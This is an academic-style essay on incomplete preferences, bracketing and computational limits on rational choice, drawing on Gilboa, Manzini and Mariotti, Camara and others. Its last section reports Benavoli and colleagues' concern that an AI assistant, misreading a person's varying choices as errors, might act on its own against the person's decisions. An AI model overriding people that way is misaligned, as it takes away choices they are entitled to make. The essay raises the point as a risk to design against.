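In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) describe a policymaker who has to decide a country's environmental policy. Complete preferences are "the goal, not the data" for her, because she starts without a ranking of the options and her job is to work one out.

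In their model she has two rankings. The first contains only preferences she could persuade any reasonable person to accept, given her aims. It can leave some options unranked, much as a criminal trial can leave guilt unsettled when the prosecution fails to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The second ranking is complete and contains preferences that nobody could convince her are wrong. It is closer to a civil case, where the court has to find for one side even on weak evidence.

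Both rankings use the same set of probability distributions. The first follows Bewley's condition and ranks one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The second follows the maxmin rule and compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Whenever the first ranks one option at least as good as another, the second does too, and it also ranks the pairs that the first leaves unranked.

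In Ellsberg's urn, the first ranking leaves both pairs of bets unranked, and the second matches the choices many people make. So the policymaker can satisfy independence in the judgments she can defend but violate it once she has to act.

Gilboa and colleagues also suggest using the axioms during deliberation. If the policymaker has already found f better than g, and last week she chose g over h, an adviser can use transitivity to argue for f over h. Using an axiom this way helps to fill gaps in her ranking one at a time, though it may never fill them all.

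But the model doesn't describe the process of thinking, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that two rankings are too few to describe how someone forms preferences. The gaps in the first ranking come from missing evidence, so if the policymaker could think forever but learned nothing new about the climate, she would keep the same set of distributions and the same gaps.

Manzini and Mariotti treat incompleteness as "cognitive vagueness". With finitely many options, they can represent a person by a utility function and a vagueness score for each pair, which is 0 if the person is clear about the pair and 1 if they are confused. The person prefers one option when its advantage in utility exceeds the score. On this account, a rational person can even be confused about every pair. But a score of 1 doesn't record why the person is confused, and the reasons can be very different:

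| The person can't rank | What would close the gap |
|---|---|
| two delivery routes whose lengths they haven't added up | a calculation |
| two wines of almost the same quality | a finer palate |
| two climate policies with uncertain effects | more evidence |
| saving their mother and saving their father | perhaps nothing |

People can't always tell which kind of gap they have. One test is to offer them more time to think. The courier with two routes has a reason to accept it, while someone who has concluded that further thought won't help does not.

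Manzini and Mariotti give an example where this test would mislead us. A man planning a first date can't decide between a cheap bar and an expensive restaurant. He could choose a cinema near both and decide after the film, but he would rather decide now because wondering about it would spoil the film. He turns down the extra time even though more thought might have helped.

Unfinished deliberation can leave a gap in a person's ranking, and it also excuses the gap, since nobody can reasonably demand an answer before the person has had time to think. This excuse doesn't support the stronger claim that a gap can be rational for someone who *has* finished thinking. Raz and others who make that claim have to rely on their arguments about conflicting values.

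### A calculator that takes too long

Completeness applies to infinitely many pairs of options, which seems too much to ask of a finite mind. *Money-Pump Arguments* responds with a calculator analogy: a person needs only a procedure for comparing any two options, not a stored ranking of them all.

This is a good answer to the worry about memory, but it doesn't address how long a comparison takes. Addition is quick, but suppose instead that a courier firm prefers whichever of two districts has the shorter best route, and that each district has 20 addresses. A program that checks every route fits on a page, but at a billion routes a second it would need nearly two years per district. With 30 addresses, it would need about 140 trillion years. Known shortcuts are much faster, but not in every case.

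Even a choice between two options can be this hard if someone describes them awkwardly. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) imagines a holding company that tells an investor its profits will be high if a particular routing problem has a solution of a certain length, and low otherwise. The investor knows what she would want in either case, but may not be able to work out which case she is in.

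If a preference is the result the procedure would give if it finished, the courier firm has a preference between the districts, and its ranking is complete. But the firm can't act on a result it will never see. If someone offers to swap one district for the other, and later to swap them back for a fee, the firm might accept both offers, just as a person with a gap in their ranking might. So the calculator reply shows that a finite mind can satisfy completeness, but not that this would protect it from a money pump.

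If a preference is instead what the firm would judge in the time available, a complete ranking is easy to get. The firm could plan each route by always going to the nearest address it hasn't visited, and rank districts by the lengths of these routes. Every district gets a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, but it will sometimes put two districts in the wrong order by the firm's own standard.

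A compromise is to use the exact method but stop it after a while. Camara, in *Tractable Choice* (2023), considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a year on the rest. Someone could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse if it hadn't found an answer. The standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time, so it excludes this shortcut, even though the shortcut seems sensible. Camara concludes that calling it rational requires a more flexible definition.

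### Deciding one thing at a time

People faced with many decisions often consider each one separately. Economists call this narrow bracketing. Suppose a cautious person gets two offers that depend on the same coin toss:

- $4 for sure, or $10 if the coin lands heads.
- $4 for sure, or $10 if the coin lands tails.

Considering each choice alone, this person prefers a sure $4 to an even chance of $10, so they take $4 twice and end up with $8. But the two bets together would have paid $10 however the coin landed.

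Narrow bracketing seems to be common. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68 to 78 per cent of subjects as narrow bracketers, depending on the experiment. Only 6 to 13 per cent considered their decisions together.

The narrow bracketer can still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, the person's choices maximise the expected value of √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the payments from the two offers. Taking $4 twice scores 4 and taking both bets scores about 3.16, so the person takes the $4 both times. Someone who maximised √(x₁ + x₂), which depends only on total income, would take the bets, because they would score about 3.16 and the $8 about 2.83. The bracketer's formula treats a dollar from one offer as a different good from a dollar from the other. The choices therefore fit the axioms only if we distinguish outcomes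 by which offer the money came from, which someone who just wants money has no reason to do.

Camara shows that limits on computation make this behaviour hard to avoid. Two decisions with two options each can be combined in four ways, but 30 such decisions can be combined in more than a billion. Camara calls a person's choices tractable if a computer could make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. Camara's theorems assume unproved but widely believed conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

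Suppose a person's choices are tractable and maximise expected utility, and they don't care which decision a payoff comes from. Camara proves that they must then choose like a narrow bracketer, with a utility function that adds up a separate term for each decision. An investor who cares only about total income therefore can't both meet these conditions and be risk-averse.

If it does matter which decision a payoff comes from, the person has more freedom. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses a town to live in, a sunscreen and a winter coat. With five towns, ten sunscreens and ten coats, there are 500 combinations. But once the town is fixed, the sunscreen doesn't affect the choice of coat. So the consumer can look at the 20 products once for each town, pick the best sunscreen and the best coat for it, and then compare the five towns. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. It becomes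 unmanageable if too many of the decisions affect one another.

Many people's aims don't divide up so neatly. For many of these, Camara proves that no tractable method of choosing that fits expected utility theory can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible payoff. Some tractable methods that violate the theory guarantee at least half of it.

A simple case shows how bracketing can lead to very poor choices. Someone is buying food for a picnic at ten shops, one item from each. Every shop sells bread and a speciality that no other shop has. The first loaf adds 2 to the value of the picnic, further loaves add nothing, and each speciality adds 1. A shopper who judges each purchase on its own buys ten loaves, for a total of 2. A "greedy" shopper, who always buys whatever adds most to the basket so far, buys one loaf and nine specialities, for a total of 11. Greedy methods don't always find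 the best option on harder menus, and an observer may then find that no utility function fits all the choices they produce.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes Camara's work to show that maximising expected utility isn't always resource-rational. This seems right about choices, but it doesn't count against the axioms as conditions on preferences. The person in Camara's theorem wants to maximise the expected value of a definite objective, so their preferences satisfy the axioms. Their choices violate the theory only because they have to use a quick method. With unlimited time, they would have no reason to violate it.

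The theorem doesn't favour any of the weaker theories either. The successful methods include greedy ones that violate continuity and others that choose partly at random, whereas Allais, Diamond and Temkin defend other kinds of violation. Camara also points out that a quick method can always memorise the best choice from any one menu. The limit therefore applies to methods that have to handle every menu, and doesn't show that a particular choice was too hard.

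### Axioms written for limited agents

Some theorists try to describe a cognitive limit by changing the axioms. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) keeps expected utility theory for each of two decisions when the result of the other is held fixed, but not for both together. One of its axioms describes a person who ignores correlation, and so is indifferent between two linked lotteries and the same two lotteries drawn separately. Such a person would treat the bets on heads and tails as if they depended on two different coins. They would think that taking both bets left a one-in-four chance of winning nothing, and would not notice that it guarantees $10.

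This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that weaker axioms don't describe limited reasoning, because the axiom captures what the person overlooks. But it contains nothing about time or effort, so we can't use it to predict who will overlook the link between the bets, or whether they would notice it after another minute's thought.

*Complexity Aversion* (2024) includes a cost of thinking. Suppose one option pays 1, 2 or 3 in three equally likely states, and another pays 2 in all of them. An ordinary expected utility maximiser who finds the two equally good must remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same third option. The agent in this theory can prefer the mixture with the constant payment because that mixture is simpler. But the axioms require the agent to understand every option fully to know how complex it is, which is strange for someone who finds complex options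 hard to understand.

### Mistaking a gap for an error

An observer can also mistake an incomplete ranking for limited reasoning. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from their choices. The person has two utility functions that sometimes conflict, but must still choose. They do so by weighting the two functions, and the weights vary slightly between occasions.

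The home buyer torn between space and location illustrates this. The country house scores 10 for space and 2 for location, and the flat scores 2 and 10, so the buyer picks the house whenever the weight on space is above one half. If the weight varies around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the buyer picks the house about 69 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a single utility function would conclude that the buyer prefers the house and chooses the flat by mistake the other 31 per cent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person's choices look like those of someone with limited powers of judgment, even if the person never misjudges either utility function.

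If the assistant is certain that it knows the person's utilities, and believes that the person often makes mistakes, it might act on its own because it expects better results than from letting the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues add that developers usually train language models on data from people who had to say which of two answers was better and couldn't say that the answers were incomparable. They propose allowing that reply and having the assistant learn several utility functions.

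The proposal assumes that gaps can be rational. A defender of completeness could say that the assistant has found a real flaw and is wrong only about what kind of flaw it is. Allowing people to decline also doesn't reveal why they decline. In another model Benavoli and colleagues discuss, a person has one utility function but can't detect small differences in utility, and also answers "both".

More of the person's choices can help separate the two explanations. Someone who only misses small differences should have no trouble choosing once the options are far apart. The home buyer keeps changing their mind even though the house and the flat differ by 8 points on each function. But they would never choose a home that was worse on both functions.
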